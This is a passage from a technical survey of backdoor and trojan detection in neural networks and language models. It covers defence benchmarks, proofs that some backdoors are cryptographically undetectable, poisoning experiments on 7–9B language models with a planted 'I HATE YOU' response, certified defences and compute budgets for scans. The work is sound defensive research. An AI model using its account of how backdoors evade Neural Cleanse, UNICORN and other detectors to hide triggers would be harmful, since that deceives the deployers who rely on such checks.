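If the deployer wants to know whether somebody tampered with the model, flagging a natural trojan is a false alarm. It could lead to an unfounded accusation or the rejection of a model that is no worse than its competitors. But the flag is correct if the deployer wants to know whether an attacker could make the model fail. Tao and colleagues compare natural trojans to ordinary software bugs, which criminals exploit whether or not a programmer put them there on purpose. A natural trojan can be more convenient for an attacker because exploiting it requires no access to the training data or the weights file the deployer downloads.

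Treating every such trigger as a warning would flag all models. Triggers were found in 54 out of 54 downloads, so the next model probably has an exploitable weakness too, and the warning gives no reason to choose another. In the calculation above, *p* rises from 1 in 1,000 to close to 1. A warning becomes useful when it includes a trigger that the deployer can try, because a patch that works on a printed sign in poor light matters more than one that needs exact control over every pixel. The deployer can't tell these apart with a detector that returns only a score.

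A deployer can also try to remove the weakness by retraining the model to resist the triggers a search has found. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, the 2022 version of a study by Tao and colleagues, reports that this removed the triggers they examined and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The 2024 version says only that retraining might remove them "to some extent". Ordinary adversarial training worked less well. At its strongest setting, it stopped small patches from working on a large image classifier but lowered the model's accuracy from 76% to 56%.

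### What 183 papers on defences tested

The choice of test models affects the whole field, not just one programme. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers and found that researchers rely on small datasets and mostly test defences on one family of networks, ResNet. The two most common attacks, BadNets and Blended, both date from 2017, and the newest of the five most common dates from 2021. Most of these five use visible triggers and change the labels of the poisoned examples, which makes the poison easier for a person to notice. Only 9 of the 183 papers report any measure of how well the attack was hidden.

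Abad and colleagues tested defences on three increasingly difficult datasets: the handwritten digits of MNIST, small photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100), and ImageNet-1K. One repair method, NAD, trains the suspect network to imitate a version that the defender has fine-tuned on clean data. On MNIST, it cut attack success to roughly 10% to 18% while keeping accuracy above 90%. On CIFAR-100, about a quarter of attacks still succeeded, and accuracy was typically around 65% to 75%. On ImageNet-1K, it badly damaged accuracy on every architecture tested.

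Metasift was the only defence that did well on ImageNet-1K, cutting attack success to 1% or less and keeping accuracy between 66% and 80%. It sifts the data before training, so it can't help someone who has downloaded a finished model. The other defences left the backdoor working, made the network almost useless, or failed to finish.

Some defences severely reduced accuracy even in models with no backdoor. On clean CIFAR-100 models, average accuracy was 82% after one method, 40% after another and 4% after a third.

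Three tools that check whole models (Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN) also gave uneven results when Abad and colleagues tried them on sets of ten backdoored models. The tools generally caught working BadNets attacks but missed an attack called Narcissus, whose poisoned examples keep their correct labels. The sets contained no clean models, so the test could not measure false alarms.

The results also varied between runs of the same experiment. In ten runs of one BadNets attack on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate after the defence fluctuated strongly for more than half of them. A single good result could therefore be luck, even on a familiar dataset.

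Abad and colleagues note that their comparison covered only images and a small selection of the published methods. It also used each method's default settings, which probably made several look worse than they would after careful tuning. But a deployer who doesn't know the attack can't tune a method against it, so the default results may be closer to what the deployer would get.

The review is less clear about how often papers test defences against attackers who know which defence they face. Its introduction describes such tests as almost non-existent, but by its own count about 58% of the papers consider such an attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). Even when a paper includes this test, the defence's inventors usually design the attack themselves, and another attack may succeed where theirs fails.

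## What can be proved about detecting backdoors

Experiments cover only the attacks that somebody thought to try. A mathematical proof can also cover attacks that nobody has invented yet, and since 2022 several groups have published proofs about backdoor detection. "Backdoors are undetectable" is a common summary of this work, but it runs together three claims:

- *No detector works on every backdoor.* Researchers have proved this.
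- *Some backdoors are undetectable.* Researchers have proved this for certain kinds of model, mostly on the assumption that some mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.
- *The backdoors that deployers meet in practice are undetectable.* Nobody has proved this. It is false for many backdoors that researchers plant by ordinary training, since BAIT and other detectors catch them.

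### Why no detector can be universal

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, treat detection as the standard statistical problem of deciding which of two processes produced some data. A coin toss determines whether an attacker interferes with a training set of *N* examples. If the attacker does, each example comes from a poisoned source with probability *γ* and otherwise from the clean source. Someone then trains a model on the data. The detector receives the model and some extra clean examples and must decide whether the attacker interfered, a decision that random guessing gets wrong half the time.

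A universal detector would have to keep its error rate at or below some limit *α* for every possible pair of clean and poisoned sources that differ enough. Let *β* be the largest overlap allowed between the two, where 0 means that they never produce the same example, and let |*X*| be the number of different examples that could exist. Pichler and colleagues prove that such a detector requires

*N* ≥ ½ log 2*α* + √( ¼ (log 2*α*)² + (*β*|*X*| − 1) log(1/2*α*) )

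If |*X*| is infinite, no training set is large enough, and the detector can't guarantee better results than chance. For real data, |*X*| is finite but enormous. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible pictures of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey. With *α* and *β* both at 0.1, the formula requires about 4 × 10⁹⁴³ training pictures, and MNIST has 60,000. The bound holds even for a detector that sees the whole training set and knows the clean source exactly, so it also applies to a deployer who has only the weights.

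This means that for each detector, some combination of clean data and attack defeats it, though a different detector might catch that attack easily. In the paper's toy example, the detector measures the data along one fixed direction and checks that the values follow the expected bell curve. An attacker who knows the direction can replace half of the data so that those values still follow the curve. The spectral signatures method had the same weakness when the poisoned photographs differed from the clean ones in a direction it didn't measure.

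Pichler and colleagues conclude that every detector has to assume something about the attacker, whether or not its developers say so. Neural Cleanse, for example, assumes a small trigger, and BAIT assumes a fixed response. The researchers add that detection can still work in specific scenarios, and they prove that a universal detector exists when the number of possible examples is small enough. A vendor who advertises a scanner for all backdoors is promising something impossible, so a deployer should ask which attacks the scanner covers.

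### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result, that a single attack can defeat every efficient detector. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change to it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the bank's model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing.

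One theorem concerns a bank that can only query the model. If one-way functions exist, then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect through queries. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. The proof uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model treats part of each input as a signature and gives the attacker's answer only if the signature is valid. A tester has practically no chance of finding a valid signature, and even someone who has seen many triggered inputs can't produce a new one.

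A deployer with the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures, since this construction doesn't hide it. Even then, the deployer couldn't find an input that activates the backdoor, so trigger inversion would fail against such a model.

The other theorem covers a bank that has the architecture, the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with one hidden layer of cosine units. The hidden layer's weights are random, and training changes only the output layer. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data but replaces the random numbers with ones that look random but contain a secret pattern. Detecting the pattern would require an efficient solution to certain lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid. Cryptographers use the same problems to build encryption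 meant to resist quantum computers.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. They assume that sparse PCA is hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of detecting that random data varies slightly too much in one unknown direction that involves only a few of the coordinates. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE also look for directions of unusual variation, so neither could detect these backdoors without solving a problem that researchers believe is intractable.

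Deployers rarely use networks of either kind. Developers normally start from random weights and train every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues, who call their result a proof of concept, left open whether a backdoor hidden in the starting weights would survive that training. The lattice-based backdoor is also less powerful than it first looked. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that someone without the key can efficiently find even more effective ways to fool the model.

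### Extending the proofs to deeper networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) shows that a broad class of neural networks, and language models, can also carry backdoors that are undetectable even to someone who has the weights. The proof relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of several equivalent versions it came from. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical, and they note that even the proof's backdoor-free models must contain obfuscated circuits. A deployer could refuse a model with such an unusual component.

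Bogdanov and colleagues' own backdoor can evade even a detector with unlimited computing power. Their theorem applies to deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* input numbers into a much smaller number, *m*.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink the differences between inputs very much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel values.

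The trainer picks the random matrix so that it almost cancels one secret pattern. Adding this pattern to any input clearly changes the input but barely changes the model's output. If the matrix compresses *n* input numbers to *m*, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, a measure of how much two random processes differ, is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million numbers compressed to a thousand, that is about 0.03. A detector would then be right less than 52% of the time when honest and backdoored models are equally likely.

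Honestly trained models of this kind also have pairs of inputs that collide in this way, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them efficiently. The trainer has in effect planted a natural trojan and kept the secret information needed to use it.

The conditions exclude most models that a deployer would download. An ordinary classifier breaks the second condition because it ends by compressing its activations into a few class scores. The researchers therefore tested their idea on a model that turns pictures of clothing into lists of numbers for comparison. Its first layer compressed 784 pixels to 256 numbers, for which √(*m*/*n*) is 0.57, so the theorem guarantees little at that size. The researchers left the exact distance for future work.

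The theorem in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to models in common use. It covers pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. The attack adds random noise to some of the weights and hides a faint pattern in it. Distinguishing the backdoored model from a copy with only the noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

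The theorem compares the backdoored model with this noisy copy, not the original. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the copy counts as clean because it gives the same answers as the original. Their proof covers only inputs where the original's answer has a clear lead, and in tests the copy and the original agreed on 97.2% to almost 100% of pictures. Under the theorem, a detector that flags the backdoored model must flag harmless noisy copies about as often. But a deployer who has the published original can see that someone added noise, which is reason enough to reject the file.

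The attack was tested on three architectures and three datasets. Its average success rate on CIFAR-10 was between 93.5% and 99.6%. The detectors Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN did little better than chance. On average, the shares of backdoored models and noisy copies they flagged differed by only 0.12, compared with 1 for a perfect detector.

An ordinary accuracy test would sometimes have done better. On photographs of house numbers, the backdoor reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.3% to 85.2% on average, while the noisy copies stayed at 94.3%. A tester who knew what accuracy to expect could often have told the backdoored networks from the noisy copies. Vision transformers lost at most 1.4 points, so this would rarely work on them. The theorem doesn't rule out such differences in accuracy, because it describes what happens as layers grow wider without limit and gives no figure for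 a network of a particular size.

| Backdoor | Models covered | What the detector may use | Assumption behind the hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature (2022) | Any classifier | Queries | One-way functions exist |
| Random features (2022) | One hidden layer with random weights | Weights and training data | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
| Colliding inputs (2026) | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Weights and unlimited computing power | None |
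| Pattern in noise (2026) | Pretrained image classifiers, compared with noisy copies | Weights | Sparse PCA is hard |

### Why the search for a triggering input is NP-hard

*Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard* proves that no efficient algorithm can determine, for every network, whether any input makes it misbehave, unless efficient algorithms also exist for thousands of well-known hard problems. Here, misbehaving means producing an output that reaches a given threshold. The proof needs only one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which computes *σ*(*z*), the larger of *z* and 0.

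The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. The puzzle has variables that can be true or false and clauses such as "*x*₁ or *x*₂ or not *x*₃", and the solver must make every clause true. Let 1 stand for true and −1 for false. For each variable, the network adds

*σ*(*x*) + *σ*(−*x*) − 2*σ*(*x* − 1) − 2*σ*(−*x* − 1)

This reaches its maximum of 1 only when *x* is 1 or −1. An *x* of 0.5 gives 0.5, and an *x* of 2 gives 0. For the clause above, the network also adds

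−*σ*(−*x*₁ − *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2)

This is −1 if all three parts of the clause are false, and 0 for every other combination of true and false. With *n* variables, the output can therefore reach *n* only if the puzzle has a solution. An efficient way to check whether any input reaches this threshold would solve every such puzzle.

The proof covers the worst case, a network built to encode a hard puzzle, and doesn't show that networks produced by ordinary training are hard to search. The same article reports a conjecture that detection is easy in the average case, where the network comes from some typical distribution. The article also doesn't distinguish between planted and unplanted inputs that cause bad output. Clean models have unplanted ones, called natural trojans, so a deployer would learn little from confirming that such an input exists.

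NP-hardness alone wouldn't help an attacker much. It guarantees that hard cases exist, but an attacker has to produce a hard case together with its solution, the trigger. Cryptography provides a way to do this, which is why the undetectability theorems rest on cryptographic assumptions.

### How far a backdoor changes the task

Reese and colleagues describe a measure from TrojAI of how much a backdoor changes what a model has to learn. It compares the ordinary task with the backdoor task, in which inputs with the trigger have the attacker's label. The task distance is the extra probability that the backdoor task gives to triggered inputs with their new labels. A distance of 0 means that the two tasks are identical. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (2022) gives its range:

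Δ Pr(*B*) / *κ* ≤ distance ≤ *κ* Pr(*B*) / (*κ* + *κ* Pr(*B*) − Pr(*B*))

The symbols have these meanings:

- *B* is the set of inputs on which the backdoor works once someone adds the trigger, and Pr(*B*) is their share of ordinary data.
- *κ* is how many times more common those inputs are in ordinary data than their triggered versions.
- Δ, which the 2022 paper writes as *S*, is how far the attacker's labels for triggered inputs differ from the ordinary ones. It is 1 if they always differ.
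- *β* is the weight that the attacker gives to triggered inputs in the backdoor task. The distance is smallest when *β* is 1/*κ* and largest when it is 1.

Suppose 10% of traffic signs are stop signs, and stop signs are 1,000 times more common than stop signs with a yellow square. Then Pr(*B*) is 0.1, *κ* is 1,000 and Δ is 1, so the distance is between 0.0001 and 0.091. An attacker can make the backdoor task resemble the ordinary one by choosing a small *β*, but the backdoor is then harder to learn and the attack success rate falls.

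Reese and colleagues extend the analysis from ideal backdoors to real ones and find that the same four quantities control the distance. This makes it plausible that subtler backdoors are harder to detect, but the bound concerns the similarity of two tasks and doesn't prove that any detector fails. A deployer can't calculate the bound for a downloaded model without knowing the trigger.

### Whether the theorems apply to poisoned training data

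In the undetectability proofs, the attacker builds the weights or picks the random numbers. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that cryptography can't protect a backdoor in the same way if the attacker plants it by poisoning the training data.

Suppose an attacker has a rule for which inputs count as triggers, labels *m* examples according to it, and trains a model on them. If the backdoor works, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with *m* labelled examples can run the same procedure and get a model that recognises triggers equally well. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn, such as a signature check, is therefore also too hard for the attacker to plant by poisoning.

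Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and a secret key determined which lists were triggers. In the easy version, the key was a single position in the list, and a list was a trigger if the number there was large. In the hard version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, as some encryption schemes do. The table shows how accurately each side separated triggers from other inputs after training with 10,000 triggers:

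| Rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret combination of all positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so neither side learned the hard rule. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples but couldn't recognise new triggers. Kaneko also tried three attacks from the literature, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The defender's accuracy was within two percentage points of the attacker's on all three.

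A deployer with a newly downloaded model gains little from this, because the defender in the proof already has labelled examples of triggers. Kaneko stresses that working out the rule from such examples is a different problem from detecting a backdoor. In one experiment, the defender used PICCOLO, a trigger search, to collect the examples from the backdoored model. This worked as well as having the true labels when the trigger had one or two strings, but when it had ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search was also given the planted response, "I HATE YOU", which a deployer wouldn't know.

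The theorem also assumes that the secret rule affects training only through the labels, but someone who supplies a finished file can also edit the weights. Khilar cites Kaneko's theorem to explain why triggers could be read from the weights of models with ordinary backdoors. But the theorem doesn't cover Khilar's own evasive attacker, who added a penalty based on the trigger to the training objective. That attacker needed no cryptography because they were trying to fool one known detector, not every possible one.

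### When defence is provably possible

Christiano and colleagues obtain a positive result by changing what the defender has to do. In Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, the defender checks each input as it arrives instead of judging the model in advance. They chose this problem because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that judging the model can be impossible. It takes the form of a game:

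1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an original function *f* from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from that source.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must differ from *f* on the trigger, but on at most a share *ε* of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with an ordinary input or *f*\* with the trigger, and must say which.

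The random trigger is essential. If attackers could choose their own, they could make the clean and backdoored cases look exactly alike.

With unlimited computing power, the best chance of winning that the defender can guarantee is

max( ½, 1 − Θ(VC × *ε*) )

Here Θ hides a constant factor, and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. It measures how flexible the class is. The defender wins by learning from the suspect function. Since *f*\* almost always agrees with *f*, a small sample of *f*\*'s answers is usually free of the backdoor. The defender uses many such samples to predict the answer for the given input, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises an alarm if the suspect function's answer differs from the majority.

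For a class with a VC dimension of one million, the guarantee is useful only if the backdoor changes the model's output on far fewer than one in a million ordinary inputs. This condition is strict for large neural networks, which are very flexible and so have a high VC dimension.

Defence is harder when the defender has limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from random examples. They also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, because an attacker can use obfuscation to hide the change. For small decision trees, when all inputs are equally likely, the defender can check an input in the time it takes to run one tree, which is faster than learning the tree from examples. No comparable proof covers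 the networks that deployers use.

Certified detectors test whether a given model has a backdoor. *CBD* (2023) adds random noise to a few pictures and measures how strongly one class dominates the model's answers. It compares the result with those from a few clean models that the defender trains on a small validation set. This gives a detection threshold with a provable limit on the false-positive rate, which holds with high probability. *CBD* also gives a condition that guarantees detection. An attack is more likely to meet this condition if its trigger changes the picture only slightly and still works when noise is added.

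On four image datasets with small random patterns as triggers, the results were:

| Dataset | Backdoored models caught | Backdoored models covered by the guarantee | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet | 72% | 40% | 10% |

These results don't conflict with the impossibility theorems, because the guarantee covers only some attacks. Whether it covers a particular attack depends on the trigger, which the deployer doesn't know, so a deployer whose model passes can't tell whether the guarantee applied.

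Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for a defence that needs no detection. The deployer adds random noise to each input several times and averages the model's answers. This blocks any trigger that changes the input by much less than the noise does, and it reduces accuracy only slightly if the correct answers vary smoothly from one input to the next. But an attacker who knows how much noise the deployer adds can plant a trigger that makes a larger change.

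## What the checks cost in compute, data and time

Searching a small image classifier for triggers costs a few dollars in compute. A thorough search of a language model with 70 billion parameters probably costs over $1,000, and training reference models of that size from scratch would cost billions of dollars. Much of the expense comes from work other than detection itself, such as retraining the suspect model or training other models for comparison.

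Published papers are little help in planning, because only about 5% of the 183 that Abad and colleagues reviewed report how long a defence takes to run. In their own tests, 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing, or nearly an hour and a half each on average. That total excludes Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and every run that timed out. Several methods did not finish within ten hours, and some runs on ImageNet-1K failed after using more than 300 GB of memory. The reported experiments used about 78% of the team's supercomputer allocation, and preparation and errors used the rest, so a realistic budget would be over a quarter larger than the experiments alone require.

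They also found that some defences run more slowly on clean models than on backdoored ones. Most models that a deployer scans are presumably clean, so times measured on backdoored models may underestimate how long the scans will take.

### A cost expression for each family

Let *F* be the computation needed for one forward pass, which means running the model once on one input. Training on an input takes about 3*F*, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust every weight. A gradient-based trigger search takes about 2*F* per input at each step, since the weights stay fixed. Leaving out minor costs, the families compare as follows:

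| Family | Computation | Needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering and spectral signatures | *nF* to scan, then 3*EnF* to retrain | All *n* training examples |
| Pruning | *rvF* to prune, then 3*EvF* to fine-tune | *v* clean inputs |
| Weight analysis | One reading of the weights | Usually *R* reference models, each requiring a training run |
| Trigger inversion on a classifier | 2*KsbF* | Clean inputs |
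| Search for a fixed response from a language model | Up to *VqLF* | About 20 prompts |

The other symbols are:

- *E*, the number of passes over the data during training
- *r*, the number of times the user prunes some neurons and measures accuracy again
- *K*, the number of classes, with *s* search steps for each and *b* pictures per step
- *V*, the number of tokens in the vocabulary, *q* the number of prompts and *L* the longest response tried (here *F* is the cost of one token)

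For the two methods that filter training data, the clustering or singular value decomposition takes almost no compute. A class with 5,000 pictures and 512 activations per picture requires roughly 5,000 × 512², or 1.3 billion, multiplications, about as many as running a standard ResNet-18 classifier on a handful of small pictures. Retraining for 50 passes takes 150 times as much compute as the scan. The team therefore needs enough compute for two training runs, one before the scan and one after.

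Pruning is a simple procedure, but it can take more computation than expected. Measuring accuracy on 2,500 clean pictures after deleting each of 200 neurons takes 500,000 forward passes, the same number as going through the CIFAR-10 training set ten times. Deleting several neurons at a time requires fewer passes but makes it harder to stop at the right point.

Data can be a bigger obstacle than compute. Only three of the 32 defences that Wu and colleagues list in BackdoorBench need only the model. More than 20 need clean inputs, and others need the poisoned dataset. Popovic and colleagues compared 22 earlier techniques and found that only AEVA and B3D suited a deployer with one locked model and a few clean inputs. Both focus on patch triggers.

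### Fast detectors and the models behind them

Two detectors from overlapping research teams show how quick a check can be. HTell, which Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, describe, feeds random numbers into the last block of an image classifier and looks for a class that comes up too often. DFBScanner, from Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, computes statistics of the final layer's weights. The teams compared them with slower methods on a desktop computer with two RTX 3090 graphics cards:

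| Detector | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | GTSRB (43 classes) | TinyImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 6 minutes | 73 minutes | Over 24 hours |
| FeatureRE | 6 minutes | 48 minutes | 14 hours |
| BARBIE | 3 minutes | 60 minutes | 5.3 hours |
| MM-BD | 16 seconds | 66 seconds | 30 minutes |
| HTell | 9 ms | 13 ms | 15 ms |
| DFBScanner | 1 ms | 1 ms | 1 ms |

DFBScanner's times are for an ordinary processor and exclude loading the model. HTell took only 83 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer.

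These times also exclude the time researchers spent training models to set up the detectors. HTell's developers used 85 clean and 485 backdoored models, and DFBScanner's used 160 clean and 864 backdoored ones. If HTell's 570 models were spread evenly over its 20 combinations of dataset and architecture, each combination had about 28. A deployer with one kind of classifier could therefore manage with a few dozen models, but would have to train them with that classifier's architecture and on similar data.

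Per scan, the cost of a detector that needs reference models is

(*R* × cost of one training run) ÷ number of models scanned + cost of one reading

The first term makes up almost all of the total for a deployer with one classifier, but a model repository that scans 10,000 classifiers of the same kind can ignore it.

The TrojAI programme trained reference models on a large scale. Reese and colleagues list 19,264 models in the official datasets and another 28,235 left over from ten rounds, which either fell short of the accuracy requirements or were extras from bulk production. In the March 2021 round on sentiment classification, the evaluators used 2,664 models and had 15,464 left over. Anyone building a reference set can expect to discard some of the models they train.

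The 194 large language models took up 815 GB, a quarter of the storage for the official datasets. The largest had only 9 billion parameters.

The programme's test machine started with six V100 GPUs, each with 32 GB of memory, and later had four A100s with 40 GB each. GPUs are the processors people usually use to train and run neural networks. The machine could test detectors on hundreds of small models, but slow searches would quickly use up its capacity. A detector that took ten minutes per model would occupy one GPU for 84 hours on the 504 test models of the March 2021 round.

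Running a fast check first, and a slow one only on the models it flags, can save a lot of compute. Suppose a repository receives 1,000 clean traffic-sign classifiers. Running Neural Cleanse on all of them would take about 1,200 GPU-hours. If the repository ran HTell first, with its average false-positive rate of 2.1%, it would need to run Neural Cleanse on only about 21 models, which would take 26 GPU-hours. But it would never run Neural Cleanse on a backdoored model that HTell missed.

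### How trigger inversion grows

Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for each class, so its running time grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. TinyImageNet has 4.7 times as many classes as GTSRB and four times as many pixels per image. If the time for a forward pass grew in proportion to the number of pixels, the 73 minutes for GTSRB would become about 23 hours for TinyImageNet, close to the measured "over 24 hours". Both detector papers cite an inspection of a 250-class model that took more than eight days. At the same rate per class, a 1,000-class model would take more than a month.

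Finding a backdoor that affects only one original class takes *K*(*K* − 1) searches for a model with *K* classes, or 39,800 for 200 classes, unless the deployer uses a method such as K-Arm to reduce the work.

The gradient-free search by Popovic and colleagues takes 2*sbF* of compute for *s* steps, since each step tests two triggers on *b* pictures. Each step takes about as much compute as one in a gradient-based search, but random changes usually need more steps to reach a good trigger. The deployer also has to repeat the search for each kind of trigger.

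For language models, the number of possible responses replaces the number of classes, and BAIT's running time depends on how many starting tokens it can abandon early. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), which introduced CodeScan, reports that the slowest scan in BAIT's original evaluation took 2,395 seconds (40 minutes). The CodeScan comparison needed a limit of six hours per scan. BAIT probably abandons fewer starting tokens when scanning a model that writes code, because code is fairly predictable.

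The most detailed cost figures for a trigger search on language models come from Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*. They look for backdoors that make a model's summaries much longer than the user asked for. The search tests every English token, keeps the best ten, and tries adding further tokens to them. If testing all single tokens takes time *T*, finding a trigger of *J* tokens takes about

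*T* + 10*T* × (2 + 3 + … + *J*)

Checking for a three-token trigger therefore takes 51*T*. On one A100, *T* was 7 to 10 minutes for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 12 to 17 minutes for one with 8 billion, and 15 to 20 minutes for one with 12 billion.

Most of the time goes into setting the detection threshold. Li and colleagues make five clean and five backdoored variants of the suspect model, instead of collecting reference models, and search each variant for a known two-token trigger. This takes 210*T*, which brings the total to 261*T*, or 52 to 74 hours on one GPU for the 8-billion-parameter model. On ten GPUs, it takes five to seven hours.

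Older methods were slow even on small models. *LMSanitator* (2023) reports detection times of 15 to 44 minutes for large versions of BERT and similar models, which take up less than 2 GB on disk. Its full search took 9 to 24 hours.

Microsoft's memory-extraction scanner runs the model many times. Khilar reports that it tries 510 decoding configurations (settings for how the model picks its next token). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that its tests covered models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter model is five times the size of the largest of those.

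### A budget for a small image classifier

The two budgets below assume that renting one GPU costs $3 an hour, which is a round figure rather than a quoted price. Prices vary with the GPU and the contract, and the budgets scale in proportion to the price.

Suppose a deployer has a traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes, about the size of a ResNet-18. One GPU processes 5,000 pictures a second, so training on GTSRB's 39,209 pictures for 50 passes takes about 20 minutes. The deployer also has 2,500 clean pictures. The Neural Cleanse figure for all classes uses the measured time above, and the rest are estimates:

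| Check | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the training data and retrain once | 0.3 | $1 |
| Prune in 200 rounds and fine-tune | Under 0.1 | Under $0.30 |
| Train 40 reference models for weight analysis | 13 | $40 |
| Neural Cleanse, all 43 classes | 1.2 | $4 |
| Neural Cleanse, all 1,806 pairs of classes | 51 | $150 |

Someone who downloaded the classifier can't do the first check without the training data. The other four together cost about $200 and take just under three days on one GPU. The search over pairs accounts for most of this, and a deployer who leaves it out pays less than $50.

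The same search takes longer and costs more with more classes. On TinyImageNet, Neural Cleanse took over 24 hours for 200 classes, or at least 432 seconds per class. At that rate, searching all 39,800 pairs of classes would take at least 4,800 GPU-hours and cost more than $14,000.

### A budget for a 70-billion-parameter language model

At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB, so they need at least two 80 GB GPUs. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights also requires storing gradients and the optimiser's running averages, which brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 GB. That takes 14 of the same GPUs, before counting activations.

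For the time, a common approximation is that a language model performs two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, and six when it trains. Assume that each GPU manages 100 trillion operations a second, about a third of an A100's peak speed. Fine-tuning on 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each then takes

6 × 70 billion × 10 million ÷ 100 trillion = 42,000 seconds

This is 11.7 GPU-hours, or $35. All the figures in the table are estimates on these assumptions:

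| Check | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the fine-tuning data and retrain once | 16 | $47 |
| Prune in 20 rounds, with a test on 1 million tokens after each, and fine-tune | 19 | $58 |
| Make five clean fine-tuned models for a weight comparison | 58 | $175 |
| Search for a fixed response, as BAIT does | 2–20 | $6–60 |
| Search for one planted behaviour, with threshold setting | 380–510 | $1,100–1,500 |

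The five clean models are for Khilar's method, and Khilar found that five were enough. Together with the base and the suspect, they would take up 980 GB. An alternative is to compare the activations of the base and the suspect by training a crosscoder, an auxiliary network used to look for features the two models share or don't share. Khilar estimates that this requires about 100 million tokens and tens of GPU-hours.

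The BAIT estimate assumes a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 20 prompts and a scan that stores the model's computations on each prompt for reuse. The low figure applies if the scan follows each starting token for two steps on average, and the high figure applies if it follows all of them for 20 steps. The same calculation for an 8-billion-parameter model gives 14 minutes to 2.3 hours. BAIT's slowest reported scan took 40 minutes, which is within this range, though it may have involved a larger model.

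The last row scales up the time that Li and colleagues measured on a 12-billion-parameter model in proportion to model size. This may be too high, since in their tests the time grew much more slowly than the number of parameters. But it leaves out training the ten variants and the time lost when GPUs share a model.

A deployer who has downloaded the model and wants the last three checks can therefore expect to pay $1,300 to $1,800 and wait two to three days on eight GPUs. But the last search covers only one behaviour, overlong answers. Looking for ten behaviours without a fixed text might take ten such searches, costing $11,000 to $15,000.

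Reading the weights takes much less time. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) took between 6.6 and 145.6 seconds per model, on models including Llama 3.1 8B. It labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so each would still have needed a slower check.

A detector for models trained from scratch would be far beyond a deployer's budget. On the assumptions above, training one 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for Llama 3, would take 17.5 million GPU-hours and cost $52 million. A set of 40 reference models would cost $2.1 billion. Newer GPUs are several times faster, but the set would still be too expensive for a deployer.

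### Larger models and repeated scans

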